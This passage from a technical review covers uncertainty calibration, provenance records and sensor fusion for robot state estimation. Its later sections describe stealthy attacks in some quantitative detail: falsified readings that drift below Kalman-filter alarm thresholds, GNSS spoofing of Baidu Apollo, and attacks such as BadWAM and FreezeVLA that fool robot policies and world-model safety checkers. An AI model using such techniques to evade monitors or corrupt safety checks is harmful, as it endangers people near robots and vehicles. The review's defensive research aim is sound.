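where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there are nine hits for every miss. Adding up the changes over $N$ steps shows that the average miss rate differs from 10% by at most about $0.91/(\gamma N)$, which is 9 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.9 points after 10,000. The argument works for any sequence of errors, exchangeable or not.

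However, a robot seldom learns the true values that the rule needs. The rule also controls only the long-run average, so a robot can miss many times in a row after entering the basement and make up for this later with intervals that are too wide.

### Calibration on unseen maps

Another approach is to calibrate each kind of situation separately and recognise the situation from images. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) does this for predictions of a robot's motion. Its method, OCULAR, starts with a Gaussian model that predicts the robot's next position and velocity. The model suits normal ground, but on slippery ground the robot moves further than predicted.

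OCULAR uses a semantic image, in which every pixel has a label such as "obstacle" or a type of ground. It projects the labels onto a flat map of the area in front of the robot, and a neural network compresses this map into six numbers. A decision tree then uses these numbers, along with the robot's velocity and action, to sort past movements into groups with similar prediction errors. OCULAR computes a conformal bound for each group from separate calibration data.

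The bound determines how much to enlarge the model's covariance. The score compares the prediction error with the stated covariance, as the NEES does, and for a correct Gaussian model of a four-component state, 90% of the squared scores fall below 7.78. If the value for movements on ice were 15.56, OCULAR would multiply the covariance there by 2. (The second number is invented.)

An earlier method by the same researchers, LUCCa, forms its groups from the robot's position on the map, velocity and action. It can learn that a particular corner is icy, but only after collecting data on that map. OCULAR leaves out position, so it can use data about ice from other maps.

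Marques and Berenson tested a simulated robot on four maps with a target coverage of 90%. For each map, they calibrated OCULAR using data from only the other three, while the competing conformal methods had data from the test map. The table gives coverage in per cent, first on normal ground and then on slippery ground.

| Map | No calibration | One factor for all ground | LUCCa | OCULAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
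| S | 89.9 / 6.4 | 100.0 / 69.7 | 91.4 / 93.4 | 90.6 / 93.4 |
| L | 90.0 / 6.4 | 100.0 / 69.1 | 91.1 / 93.8 | 90.8 / 93.7 |
| H | 90.0 / 6.4 | 100.0 / 61.8 | 91.0 / 93.9 | 91.2 / 91.0 |
| U | 89.9 / 6.4 | 100.0 / 71.6 | 90.6 / 93.8 | 90.5 / 93.8 |

The uncalibrated model was nearly perfect on normal ground and almost always wrong on slippery ground. A single correction factor was too large for normal ground and too small for slippery ground, even though it came from the same map. OCULAR did about as well as LUCCa, even though OCULAR used no data from the test map.

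They also ran each method 30 times on every map with a planner that avoided obstacles. The robot reached all its goals without a collision in all 120 runs each with OCULAR and LUCCa, but in only 12 runs without calibration and in none with the single factor. With the single factor, the enlarged uncertainty regions overlapped obstacles in every plan the planner considered, so the robot could not steer away from them. On a single map, 30 successes in 30 runs are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

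In a more realistic simulation of three snowy road junctions, OCULAR used camera images as well as velocity and action. Its coverage was between 90.1% and 91.5% on both kinds of ground, and all 90 planning runs succeeded. When Marques and Berenson removed the images, coverage on ice fell to 76–82%, and the robot failed in all 30 runs on one of the maps.

These results are consistent with the rule that conformal guarantees need exchangeable data. Although the maps are new, Marques and Berenson assume that movements on them are exchangeable with those in the calibration data, and that ice is equally slippery everywhere. The robot must already have driven on some ice. If the ice on a new map looked the same but was twice as slippery, OCULAR would apply the old factor, making the covariance too small.

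The guarantee also covers only one step, which lasts 0.05 seconds in the first simulation and 0.2 seconds in the second. At 1.5 m/s, the delivery robot would travel 7.5 cm or 30 cm per step. OCULAR plans eight or nine steps ahead by chaining its corrected predictions and using its map to estimate what the camera will see later. Marques and Berenson claim no guarantee for these chained predictions. If each step had exactly 90% coverage and misses were independent, all nine steps would stay inside their regions only 39% of the time. The successful runs suggest that the chained predictions are useful even without a guarantee.

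The simulator gave the robot its exact position and velocity, correct distances and correct labels for every pixel. OCULAR therefore shows that a robot's motion model can stay calibrated in new places when its perception is perfect. It does not test whether the perception stays calibrated there. Marques and Berenson also report that some settings of the network and the decision tree lead to coverage below the target.

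### Odometry and robot policies

Evidence about perception in new places is thinner. Kim and colleagues write that uncertainty estimates from learned odometry are often unreliable, especially under distribution shift or degraded sensing, but their tests of MUSE do not measure the effect of a new place. They trained and tested it in the same machine hall, and they flew all the drones in their own dataset in a single 3 × 5 × 7 m arena. Two earlier methods that learn a covariance from images, DICE and D-DICE, had an ENCE of 0.43–0.77 in the machine hall, well above MUSE's. Researchers would therefore need to test the same estimator in both the old and new buildings to tell whether the change of building caused a poor score.

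The audit of 3D reconstruction by Deng and colleagues comes closer to such a test. Recalibrated confidence missed its target coverage in most new scenes, even though these came from the same dataset, a fairly mild change. In a small test of the video world model C³, calibration worsened by only about 3 points under unfamiliar conditions.

Vision-language-action (VLA) policies map camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly to actions without reporting a state estimate, so the natural way to define their calibration is by task success. A calibrated policy should succeed at about 80% of the tasks it starts with 80% confidence. But a policy trained to imitate people may only give a probability for each action, which mostly reflects how often people chose that action in similar scenes. If half of them went round a chair on the left and half on the right, the policy might give each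 action a probability of 50% even though both nearly always succeed. It can also give a familiar action a high probability in a new scene where that action fails.

Checking a VLA policy's confidence therefore means running whole tasks in both familiar and changed conditions, which is slow. With a true success rate of 80%, the observed rate over 50 runs will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, so a test of that size can miss a moderate loss of calibration. For world models that act as safety checkers, Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark that records the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the actual outcome together, as needed to count how often a "safe" prediction was wrong.

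### Lost ranking and missing warnings

Lost calibration is the best-supported failure, with direct evidence from distorted photographs and from 3D reconstruction of new scenes. Ranking held up better in the reconstruction audit, where confidence still ranked errors fairly well even where it understated them by more than half. However, Trust3R's uncertainty and MASt3R's own confidence both failed at the edges of transparent objects, despite ranking errors reasonably well overall. An engineer who looked only at the overall ranking would miss this failure, which could lead the robot to drive into glass.

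Confidence can give some warning that an input is unfamiliar. Most of the unfamiliar inputs that Hendrycks and Gimpel tried got lower confidence than familiar ones. But a robot has to judge one image at a time, usually against a threshold chosen in advance, and the lower confidence may still be above it. The digit classifier gave random noise lower confidence than real digits 90% of the time, yet its mean confidence in the noise was 91%. A threshold of 80% would have let more than half of the noise through. A threshold of 99% would have caught more of it, but an engineer who had seen only real digits would have little reason to choose one so strict.

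A few measurements in the new building can reveal a large drop in coverage that the robot's reported confidence does not show. Suppose the engineer uses a tape measure to check 20 of the delivery robot's 90% intervals. If coverage is still 90%, there is only a 4% chance that five or more intervals miss the measured value. If coverage has fallen to 50%, five or more will almost certainly miss. If it has fallen to 78%, as in the earlier example, five or more will miss less than half the time, so 20 measurements are too few to reliably detect a moderate decline. The engineer should also measure some glass walls on purpose, because a random sample of 20 might contain none.

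## What should a provenance record contain, and how does it change the estimate?

Suppose the engineer's tape measurements show that the rangefinder misjudges glass. The robot has already used the rangefinder's readings to update its map and locate itself. The stored means and covariances do not show which results depend on those readings, so the engineer must discard all of the results or none. A provenance record would show which ones to discard. It can also change the estimate, because the right way to combine two estimates depends on whether they share data.

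### A record for one statement

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to lift a box onto a rack, and its software holds that "the top shelf is clear" with a probability of 93%. The robot has not seen the whole shelf at once, so the statement has several parts. At 14:05:00 the record might look like this (all entries are invented):

| | Left half is clear | Right half is clear | Back corner is clear | This is the top shelf of rack 4 |
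|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Observed | Remembered | Inferred by a language model | Predicted |
| Source | Depth camera | Depth camera | Work order: "rack 4 emptied" | Wheel sensors, starting from a floor marker |
| Time | 14:04:59.6 | 13:43:00 | 09:12 | Marker read at 14:04:20 |
| Calibration | 2 October | 2 October | None | 5 March |
| Model version | Occupancy network 3.2 | Occupancy network 3.1 | May release | Motion model 1.4 |
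| Authentication | Camera signature valid | Camera signature valid | Author of order unverified | None |
| Rejected measurements | 1 of 6 images, too dark | None | None | 1 marker reading, NIS 9.1 |

The evidence behind the 93% varies greatly across the shelf. The robot saw the left half less than a second ago, but nobody has checked the back corner since at least the morning. If the rejected marker reading was right, the robot is at a different rack, and its fresh image shows the wrong shelf.

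The status row matters most for world models, which produce predicted and corrected latent states in the same format. Without a label, a planner could treat a predicted shelf as an observed one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says robots should distinguish observed, inferred and assumed state when they interpret instructions. Liu and colleagues list "feedback provenance" as a security objective, meaning that memory, maps, logs and tool outputs should remain attributable and trustworthy.

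When a conclusion comes from a language model, the record should also list the model's inputs. If the model's report that the shelf was clear was based on a log entry, and that entry was based on the depth camera's image, the report is not a second observation of the shelf.

### Double counting

Suppose two programs each estimate the distance to the shelf with a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the fused variance follows from adding the inverses:

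$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1} = 2, \qquad P = 0.5$$

But if both programs used the same depth image and made the same error, averaging their outputs gives the same distance with the same error, so the true variance is still 1. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) uses the term "naive fusion" for applying this formula to correlated estimates. *Decentralized Data Fusion* (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues) uses "data incest" for the underlying problem of counting common information several times.

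Two robots can double-count information just by exchanging estimates. Robots A and B start with independent estimates of variance 1. A sends its estimate to B, which correctly computes a fused variance of 0.5. B sends the result back, and A fuses it with its original estimate as if the two were independent. A then reports a variance of 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. The true variance is 0.56, because A's original error now has a weight of two thirds and B's has a weight of one third. A's new estimate is therefore less accurate than the one it received from B.

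A robot working alone can make the same mistake. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the reuse of map priors as one source of unknown correlations. If the delivery robot builds a map from rangefinder readings and later treats the map as independent of those readings, it counts them twice.

Double counting also affects yes-or-no statements. Suppose a detector outputs "clear" for 90% of clear shelves and 10% of occupied ones. One "clear" output raises the probability that a shelf is clear from 50% to 90%, and two independent ones raise it to 98.8%. If the second output comes from rerunning the detector on the same image, the probability should stay at 90%.

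### Covariance intersection

In the late 1990s, Julier and Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection, a rule for fusing estimates whose correlation is unknown. The derivation is short for a single quantity. Let the two estimates have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, and let the fused estimate give weight $k$ to the first and $1-k$ to the second. Its error is $ke_1 + (1-k)e_2$, and the variance of this error depends on the unknown correlation between $e_1$ and $e_2$.

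An inequality removes the correlation. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, and any $\omega$ between 0 and 1,

$$(a+b)^2 \le \frac{a^2}{\omega} + \frac{b^2}{1-\omega}$$

because the right side minus the left side equals $\big((1-\omega)a - \omega b\big)^2 / \big(\omega(1-\omega)\big)$, which cannot be negative. Setting $a = ke_1$ and $b = (1-k)e_2$ and averaging over the possible errors gives

$$\text{true variance} \le k^2\,\frac{P_1}{\omega} + (1-k)^2\,\frac{P_2}{1-\omega}$$

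The right side is the variance that would result from fusing two independent estimates with the larger variances $P_1/\omega$ and $P_2/(1-\omega)$. The best weight therefore follows from the same calculation as the Kalman gain, and the result is

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{CI}}} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad \hat x_{\text{CI}} = P_{\text{CI}}\left(\frac{\omega\,\hat x_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,\hat x_2}{P_2}\right)$$

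For states with several components, matrix inverses replace the divisions. Engineers usually choose the $\omega$ that minimises either the trace (the sum of the variances) or the determinant of the fused covariance.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) applies the rule to two estimates of variance 1. With $\omega = 0.5$, the inverse variance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the fused variance is also 1, and any other $\omega$ gives the same result. This variance is exactly right if both estimates rest on the same measurement.

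*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that covariance intersection gives the optimal bound for fusing two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. With three or more estimates, it is not necessarily optimal.

### The cost when sources are independent

If the two estimates of variance 1 are independent, their average has a true variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection still gives 1, which makes the standard deviation about 41% too large. The gap grows with the number of sources. The average of ten independent estimates of variance 1 has a variance of 0.1, but covariance intersection still gives 1, so a planner would be as cautious as if the robot had taken a single reading. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this overestimate to the rule treating all data as totally correlated, with no way to use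 independent information.

With unequal variances, the rule may not fuse the estimates at all. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby give the example of variances of 1 and 4, where the best $\omega$ is 1 and the result is just the better estimate. In the corridor example, which has the same variances, covariance intersection would return the rangefinder's 12.0 m with a variance of 1, and the prediction of 10.0 m would have no influence. The Kalman filter's 11.6 m with a variance of 0.8 is better there because the errors are independent.

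Covariance intersection does better when the sources are accurate in different directions. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 along the corridor and 16 across it, and another has the reverse. The combined estimate has a variance of about 1.9 in each direction, so the total is 3.8, compared with 17 for either sensor alone. If the errors were known to be independent, the combined total would be half as large.

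Covariance intersection's guarantee also requires each input's stated covariance to be at least as large as its actual error covariance. The method therefore does not correct a learned estimator that becomes overconfident in a new building.

### Fusing with a record

A provenance record can show which fusion rule applies. If two estimates have no common inputs and no other shared source of error, the estimator can add their inverse variances. If they share a known, independent piece of information with variance $P_c$, the estimator can subtract the duplicate:

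$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P_1} + \frac{1}{P_2} - \frac{1}{P_c}$$

When robot A receives its own estimate back from B, the record shows that the shared part is A's original estimate, which has variance 1. The combined inverse variance is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so A correctly reports a variance of 0.5.

Often only part of the error is shared. Suppose two robots each have an estimate with variance 1, of which 0.4 comes from a map they both use and 0.6 from their own independent sensors. Split covariance intersection inflates only the part that may be correlated. With $\omega = 0.5$, each variance becomes 0.4/0.5 + 0.6 = 1.4, and fusing the two estimates gives a variance of 0.7. If the map error is identical for both robots, 0.7 is also the true variance of the fused estimate.

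| What the estimates share | Naive fusion | Covariance intersection | Fusion with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.5 (too small) | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 (too large) | 0.5 |
| A map error of variance 0.4 | 0.5 (too small) | 1 (too large) | 0.7 |

*Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that also uses the correlated parts of the errors, such as process noise that all the robots observe. *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection* (Noack, Sijs and colleagues) addresses estimates that share information when the estimator does not know what that information is.

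### What existing interfaces carry

Many robots use ROS, the open-source Robot Operating System, to pass estimates between programs. Its *PoseWithCovarianceStamped* message contains a timestamp, a coordinate frame and a *PoseWithCovariance*, which holds a position and orientation with a 6 × 6 covariance matrix. Neither format has a field for the contributing sensors, their calibration or the rejected measurements. The channel on which a message arrives may identify the program that sent it, but not the inputs that the program fused.

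Nav2, the standard navigation software for ROS 2, does not require a positioning system to report uncertainty. According to Nav2's *State Estimation*, the system must provide the transform that places the robot's odometry frame on the map, but position messages and other metadata are optional. A standard ROS transform contains a translation, a rotation, a timestamp and frame names, but no covariance. Nav2's own AMCL localiser does publish a covariance separately.

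The ROS message for satellite positions, *sensor_msgs/NavSatFix Message*, includes some provenance. It has a code for whether the covariance is unknown, approximate, known only on the diagonal or fully known, so a planner can distinguish a covariance based on the receiver's own error figures from one approximated from satellite geometry. ROS 2's *sensor_msgs/msg/NavSatStatus Message* adds which satellite systems the receiver used and whether it had corrections from other satellites or from ground stations.

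Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), which reports accuracy and integrity separately. The accuracy category gives a radius that should contain the position error 95% of the time. The integrity category gives a larger containment radius, and a separate integrity level gives the chance that the error exceeds this radius without an alert. US rules require an accuracy radius below 0.05 nautical miles (93 m) and a containment radius below 0.2 nautical miles (370 m). They also limit the chance of exceeding the containment radius without an alert to 1 in 10 million per hour when the aircraft's equipment is working. If the errors were Gaussian and just met the accuracy limit, the probability of an error above 370 m would be below 1 in $10^{20}$. The integrity figures therefore cover rare faults that a covariance for ordinary noise does not.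 No ROS pose message has a field for integrity.

The European satellite system Galileo offers proof of origin for its navigation messages, which contain the satellites' orbit and clock data. The satellites broadcast authentication tags that their operators compute with a secret key, and release the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver uses the key to check the message it has already stored. To forge a valid tag, an attacker would have needed the key before its release. The check does not cover the signal's arrival time, from which the receiver computes its distance to the satellite.

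PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording provenance, links entities, such as an image or a map, to the activities that used or generated them and to the agents responsible. The shelf statement would be an entity generated by one run of the occupancy network, and that run would have used the depth image and the calibration file. PROV can also record when an entity stopped being valid. It has no standard field for a covariance, but engineers can add their own attributes.

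| Interface | Stated error | Origin of the estimate | Authentication in the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROS pose with covariance | 6 × 6 covariance | Time and frame | No |
| Transform required by Nav2 | None | Time and frames | No |
| ROS satellite position | 3 × 3 covariance and how it was obtained | Satellite systems and type of correction | No |
| ADS-B | Accuracy and integrity categories | Aircraft identity | No |
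| Galileo navigation message | None for the receiver's position | Satellite and time | Yes |
| W3C PROV | None built in | Full chain of inputs and processing | No |

None of these has a standard field for rejected measurements. A robot maker could combine PROV's links with a ROS covariance and an integrity figure like ADS-B's, but different makers would also have to agree on the extra fields their programs use.

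### How a planner can use the record

One use of a provenance record is to expire old facts. Suppose people put something on the shelf once every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that nobody has done so in the 22 minutes since the robot saw the right half is $e^{-22/120}$, or about 83%. If the robot was 95% sure then that the right half was empty, it should now be about 79% sure. A planner that requires 90% should discard the memory after about six and a half minutes. It should measure age from when the image was taken rather than from the latest message, because software may keep republishing an old fact with a new timestamp. SparkLab's survey recommends explicit limits on the age of data and restrictions on what the robot may do once its data exceeds them.

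The planner can also require two independent sources before a risky action. Suppose each of two cameras wrongly reports an occupied shelf as clear 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. But if a shared calibration file causes 4 of those 10 percentage points and the remaining errors are independent, both are wrong about 4.4% of the time. The calibration row of the record would show that the cameras share the file. SparkLab's survey notes that sensors may also share processors, power supplies and environmental sensitivities.

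Even a small fused covariance may depend almost entirely on one source. Graf computes each source's share of the information about each direction of the state. In the corridor, the prediction supplies 0.25 of the 1.25 units of inverse variance and the rangefinder supplies 1, so their shares are 20% and 80%. The rangefinder's share equals the Kalman gain. In Graf's tunnel example, a camera supplies 82% of the information about a poorly determined direction, so losing the camera would be especially harmful in that direction. These shares assume independent errors and accurate noise models. Graf's examples are calculations rather than tests of a planner.

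When a sensor turns out to be faulty, the planner can follow the record's links and withdraw every conclusion that used its data. Suppose the warehouse robot discovers that something knocked its depth camera out of position at 13:30. It marks both halves of the shelf as unknown and withdraws any later conclusion that the rack has room for three boxes. The work order is unaffected, but the robot has no direct observation left and must look again with another sensor.

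For a single linear update, the estimator can remove a measurement exactly. In the corridor, subtracting the rangefinder's contribution leaves an inverse variance of 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, which is the original variance of 4. The mean becomes

$$\frac{1.25 \times 11.6 - 1 \times 12.0}{0.25} = 10.0 \text{ m}$$

which is the original prediction. After many moves and nonlinear updates, simple subtraction no longer works, because the faulty readings also affected the slopes that the filter computed and the measurements that it rejected. The estimator then has to start from an earlier state and process the stored measurements again without the faulty sensor. The rejected measurements are needed too, since some of them may have been right.

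### Limits of a record

Data from an authentic source can still be wrong. Galileo's authentication can confirm that a navigation message is genuine even if the signal bounced off a building on its way to the receiver, which makes the measured distance too long. In the shelf example, the knocked camera would keep signing its images correctly. The provenance record itself can also contain errors. On Ingenuity's sixth flight, a record would have repeated the wrong timestamps unless something else had checked them.

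Complete records also take a lot of space. A ROS covariance has 36 numbers of 8 bytes each, or 288 bytes. The common type of ADS-B message has only 7 bytes for its data, which helps explain why aircraft send categories instead of a covariance. If a filter uses 50 measurements per second and records a 16-byte identifier for each, the history of one estimate takes 2.9 MB after an hour. A robot can keep the full history on board and send only a short reference to it, but another robot that loses its connection then cannot check whether the two robots' data overlaps. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby argue that in large vehicle networks it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor supplied what. Covariance intersection remains useful in such cases because it needs no history.

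The record for a learned fusion network can list the camera image, laser scan and model version that went in, but not which of them determined the output. Engineers can switch off one sensor and see what gets worse, but Graf points out that they must repeat this for every configuration. The result can also mislead, because a network that was never trained on blank camera images may respond to them in unusual ways. If the camera later proves faulty, the safe choice is to withdraw every estimate the network made using its images, including those that depended mainly on the laser.

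## Can an attacker make a state estimate wrong without raising its uncertainty?

An attacker can easily make a Kalman filter's estimate wrong without raising its uncertainty. The covariance update doesn't use the measured value, so a falsified reading with unchanged timing and stated noise produces the same covariance as the true reading would have. The variance of 1 m² for the delivery robot's rangefinder describes the scatter of genuine readings and doesn't limit the error of a falsified one.

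A learned estimator computes its uncertainty from its input, so false input can raise or lower that uncertainty. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can target the calibration itself and make a system overconfident.

### Drift below the alarm threshold

The normalised innovation squared (NIS) does use the measurements, and it catches large, sudden falsifications. But it compares each reading with the filter's prediction, which contains the error from earlier false readings.

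Suppose the delivery robot has been driving for a long time, where each move adds 0.01 m² of variance and each rangefinder reading has a variance of 1 m². Its stated standard deviation has settled at 31 cm and its gain at about 0.095. An attacker now controls the rangefinder and keeps every innovation 0.5 m higher than it would otherwise be. The average NIS rises from 1 to 1.23, well within the range of 0.65–1.43 expected from a correct filter over 50 readings. The extra 0.5 m shifts the estimate by 4.8 cm at each reading, so after 50 readings the estimate is wrong by 2.4 m, while the stated standard deviation is still 31 cm.

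How far the error can grow depends on the quantity being estimated. For a constant shift in the innovations, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, derive the size of the average error after $n$ readings as

$$c\,(\lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^n)$$

where $c$ is the gain times the shift, here 4.8 cm, and $\lambda$ is the factor by which an existing error grows or shrinks between readings. A position error stays as it is ($\lambda = 1$), so the total grows without limit. If errors shrank by a tenth each time ($\lambda = 0.9$), the total would level off at $9c$, or 43 cm. If they grew on their own, the attacker would need ever larger falsifications, which would eventually become detectable.

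Other tests can detect this attack sooner. Without an attack, the plain average of 50 innovations has a standard deviation of 0.15 m, so an average of 0.5 m would stand out. Detecting a shift of 0.1 m equally clearly would take about 25 times as many readings, and by then the position error would be five times as large.

Some attacks leave less evidence. If the filter predicts 10.0 m and the true reading is 12.0 m, an attacker could replace the reading with 8.0 m. The NIS is 0.8 either way, but the filter now corrects its estimate in the wrong direction. *When Stealth Requires Memory* (2026) shows that reversing innovations like this can be undetectable by any innovation test if the noise is Gaussian, but generally leaves a trace if it isn't. For attacks fixed in advance, *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) finds that changes to the measurements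 alone always leave a trace in the innovations, but an attack that disturbs the system itself may not. The result doesn't guarantee that a test will find the trace before the robot hits something.

Tests with random faults can make a detector look better than it is. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) compares a random bias with an optimised one in a simulated Kalman filter. Both caused estimation errors of similar size, but the random bias kept the test statistic above the alarm threshold, while the optimised one was unlikely to be detected.

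### Satellite spoofing against a self-driving car

A robot with several sensors should be harder to mislead, since the other sensors can correct a false reading. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) tests this on the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a system then used in self-driving taxis in China. The software combines satellite positions with inertial measurements and with laser (LiDAR) scans matched to a detailed map. The attacker follows the car and falsifies only its satellite positions.

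Shen and colleagues first searched for the largest error an attacker could cause in ten seconds. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, it was less than 8 cm. On a recorded real drive, it was less than the 0.9 m needed to take a car off a local road in 76% of the ten-second windows. But in 14% of the windows, the error exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially. The false positions had moved the estimate so far that the correct laser positions failed the chi-square test, and the software rejected them. They call this the take-over effect.

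Take-overs occurred mostly when the filter and the laser system already had relatively high stated uncertainty, because the filter then gave more weight to the satellite positions. The stated uncertainty therefore gave some indication of when the car was vulnerable, but not of whether anyone was attacking it. Once the filter discards the laser positions, its covariance may grow a little, as it would if the laser were switched off, but the disagreement itself does not increase it.

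The table shows how often attacks lasting up to two minutes succeeded.

| Attack | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random false positions, one recorded drive | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Attack settings chosen in advance, average | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Best settings for each drive, lowest result of six drives | 97% | 91.3% |

The last row assumes that the attacker uses the settings that worked best on that drive, so the middle row is more realistic. All the results come from replaying recorded sensor data with false positions added. For five of the six drives, Shen and colleagues had no suitable map, so they assumed that the laser-based position estimates were perfect, which should have made the attack harder.

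Later papers still treat the problem as open. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) says fused localisation may be vulnerable to spoofing that fits the vehicle's expected motion. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) makes the same point about false routes that follow real roads. It proposes checking whether the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions matches the one the car's cameras show.

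The attacker may also need to know less about the system than early theorists assumed. Without a model of the vehicle, its estimator or its detectors, ud din and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings of normal vehicle messages. The resulting attack moved a simulated electric car 2.51 m out of its lane without triggering any of five intrusion detectors. On a test rig with real truck hardware, it changed the speed by about 8 km/h and stayed below the alarm threshold. The attack requires access to an in-vehicle network whose messages are not authenticated, and driving conditions like those in the recordings.

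Liu and colleagues describe BadWAM, a 2026 attack on a robot policy that combines prediction and action. BadWAM can make the robot carry out a wrong action while the predicted future looks normal, so inspecting the prediction would not reveal the attack.

### The predictive safety illusion

When a robot uses a world model to check safety, a gate permits a proposed action if the model predicts no violation. Liu and colleagues use the term "predictive safety illusion" for cases where that prediction is confident but wrong.

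In one example, an attacker puts a specially designed sticker near a glass door, and the robot's policy proposes to move towards an object behind the door. The checker starts from the same corrupted view of the scene, so it predicts no obstacle for the next three seconds and approves the action. The robot then hits the door. The checker's rules and physics are correct, and only its starting state is false. An attacker could also corrupt what the model has learned about motion or the safety rules it applies, or lower its uncertainty about an unfamiliar state below the gate's threshold.

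Small errors in the starting state can remove much of a safety filter's benefit. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested a filter that tries a robot arm's next action in an exact copy of the simulation and looks for an alternative if it predicts a violation, such as pushing the wrong object by more than 5 mm. With one leading policy, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and 23.5 on another. Random errors in the object positions, with a median of 3.18 mm, removed 70% of the gain on the first set. They removed 34% of the gain on the second, but that loss could be due to chance.

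The median error was also a poor predictor of the damage. A network that estimated positions from images had a median error of 0.56 mm for objects the robot was not meant to move, but a tenth of these errors exceeded 3.4 mm. The filter kept 6.5 percentage points less of its gain with this network than with random errors of a similar median. The network was less accurate for the objects the robot was handling, and in 25% of decisions its errors made the filter treat a rule as already broken, so the filter could not flag a new violation. These tests had no attacker, and someone who could choose the errors could presumably do more harm with errors of the same size.

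*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the latest observation, and becomes more cautious as the two diverge. The filter should help when the world model predicts badly, but like other measures of surprise, it would miss a door that the sticker hides in every image.

### Counting false approvals

Liu and colleagues argue that a safety checker should be scored mainly on how often the actions it predicts to be safe turn out to be unsafe. They found no public benchmark that measures this. Existing safety benchmarks record the harm a robot causes, and tests of world models measure prediction quality on clean data.

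Researchers following their protocol keep such paired logs for every attacked episode. They also state where the attack enters the system, search for the situations in which it works best instead of averaging over fixed ones, and keep measuring after the attack ends, in case corrupted data remains in the robot's memory.

The protocol does not specify what to divide the false approvals by, and the choice matters. Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 actions, of which 40 are dangerous (all numbers are invented):

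| | Normal conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions approved | 900 | 900 |
| Safe actions blocked | 60 | 60 |
| Dangerous actions approved | 10 | 30 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 30 | 10 |
| Share of approved actions that are dangerous | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Share of dangerous actions blocked | 75% | 25% |

The checker now misses three quarters of the dangerous actions, but this is easy to overlook because 97% of the actions it approves are safe. Liu and colleagues also list the share of dangerous actions blocked as a metric, but it can't be calculated from a real robot's log because nobody learns what a blocked action would have done. Measuring it requires a simulator or a controlled replay.

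*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that engineers can measure a detector's false alarms on ordinary data, but that missed attacks are harder to estimate without representative examples of attacks.

### Attacks that force caution

If an uncertainty gate stops the robot whenever its uncertainty is high, an attacker can also stop the robot by raising that uncertainty. With a Kalman filter, the attacker only has to block the sensor. In the corridor example, the variance grows by 0.01 m² per move when no readings arrive, and a gate set at a standard deviation of 0.5 m would stop the robot after 16 moves. With a learned estimator, glare or an unfamiliar pattern in front of the camera might have the same effect. If the robot asks a person for help instead of stopping, the attacker can keep that person busy with requests.

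Attackers can also create false evidence of danger. For example, they can send laser pulses into a car's LiDAR so that the car detects a vehicle ahead that does not exist. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports a defence that cut the mean success rate of such spoofing to about 2.3%. Liu and colleagues also list FreezeVLA, a 2025 attack that makes a vision-language-action policy stop acting. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when the robot is in a lane of traffic.

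Defending against both kinds of attack requires a compromise, because a looser alarm threshold makes the robot harder to stop but lets larger errors go undetected. For example, *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets the threshold to the largest difference in its data between satellite positions and the car's other sensors. This avoids alarms over ordinary sensor error, but a false position within that difference would also pass.

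### What the defences assume

Redundant sensors help only if enough of them are correct. If a robot has only two and they disagree, it can't tell which is false. A majority vote needs at least $2k+1$ independent sensors to tolerate $k$ false ones, so tolerating one takes three. Apollo's software had three kinds of sensor, but the inertial unit measures only motion, so just two of them supplied a position on the map. Later defences add further references. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) lists mobile-phone signals, Wi-Fi signals and secured roadside equipment, but the robot must be able to reach these references to use them.

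A physical invariant, as Akowuah and Kong define it, is a property that always holds because the system obeys physical laws. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, use the equations of motion of a drone or car to predict what its sensors should measure. For each sensor, their detector keeps a running score:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\ S + |r| - b)$$

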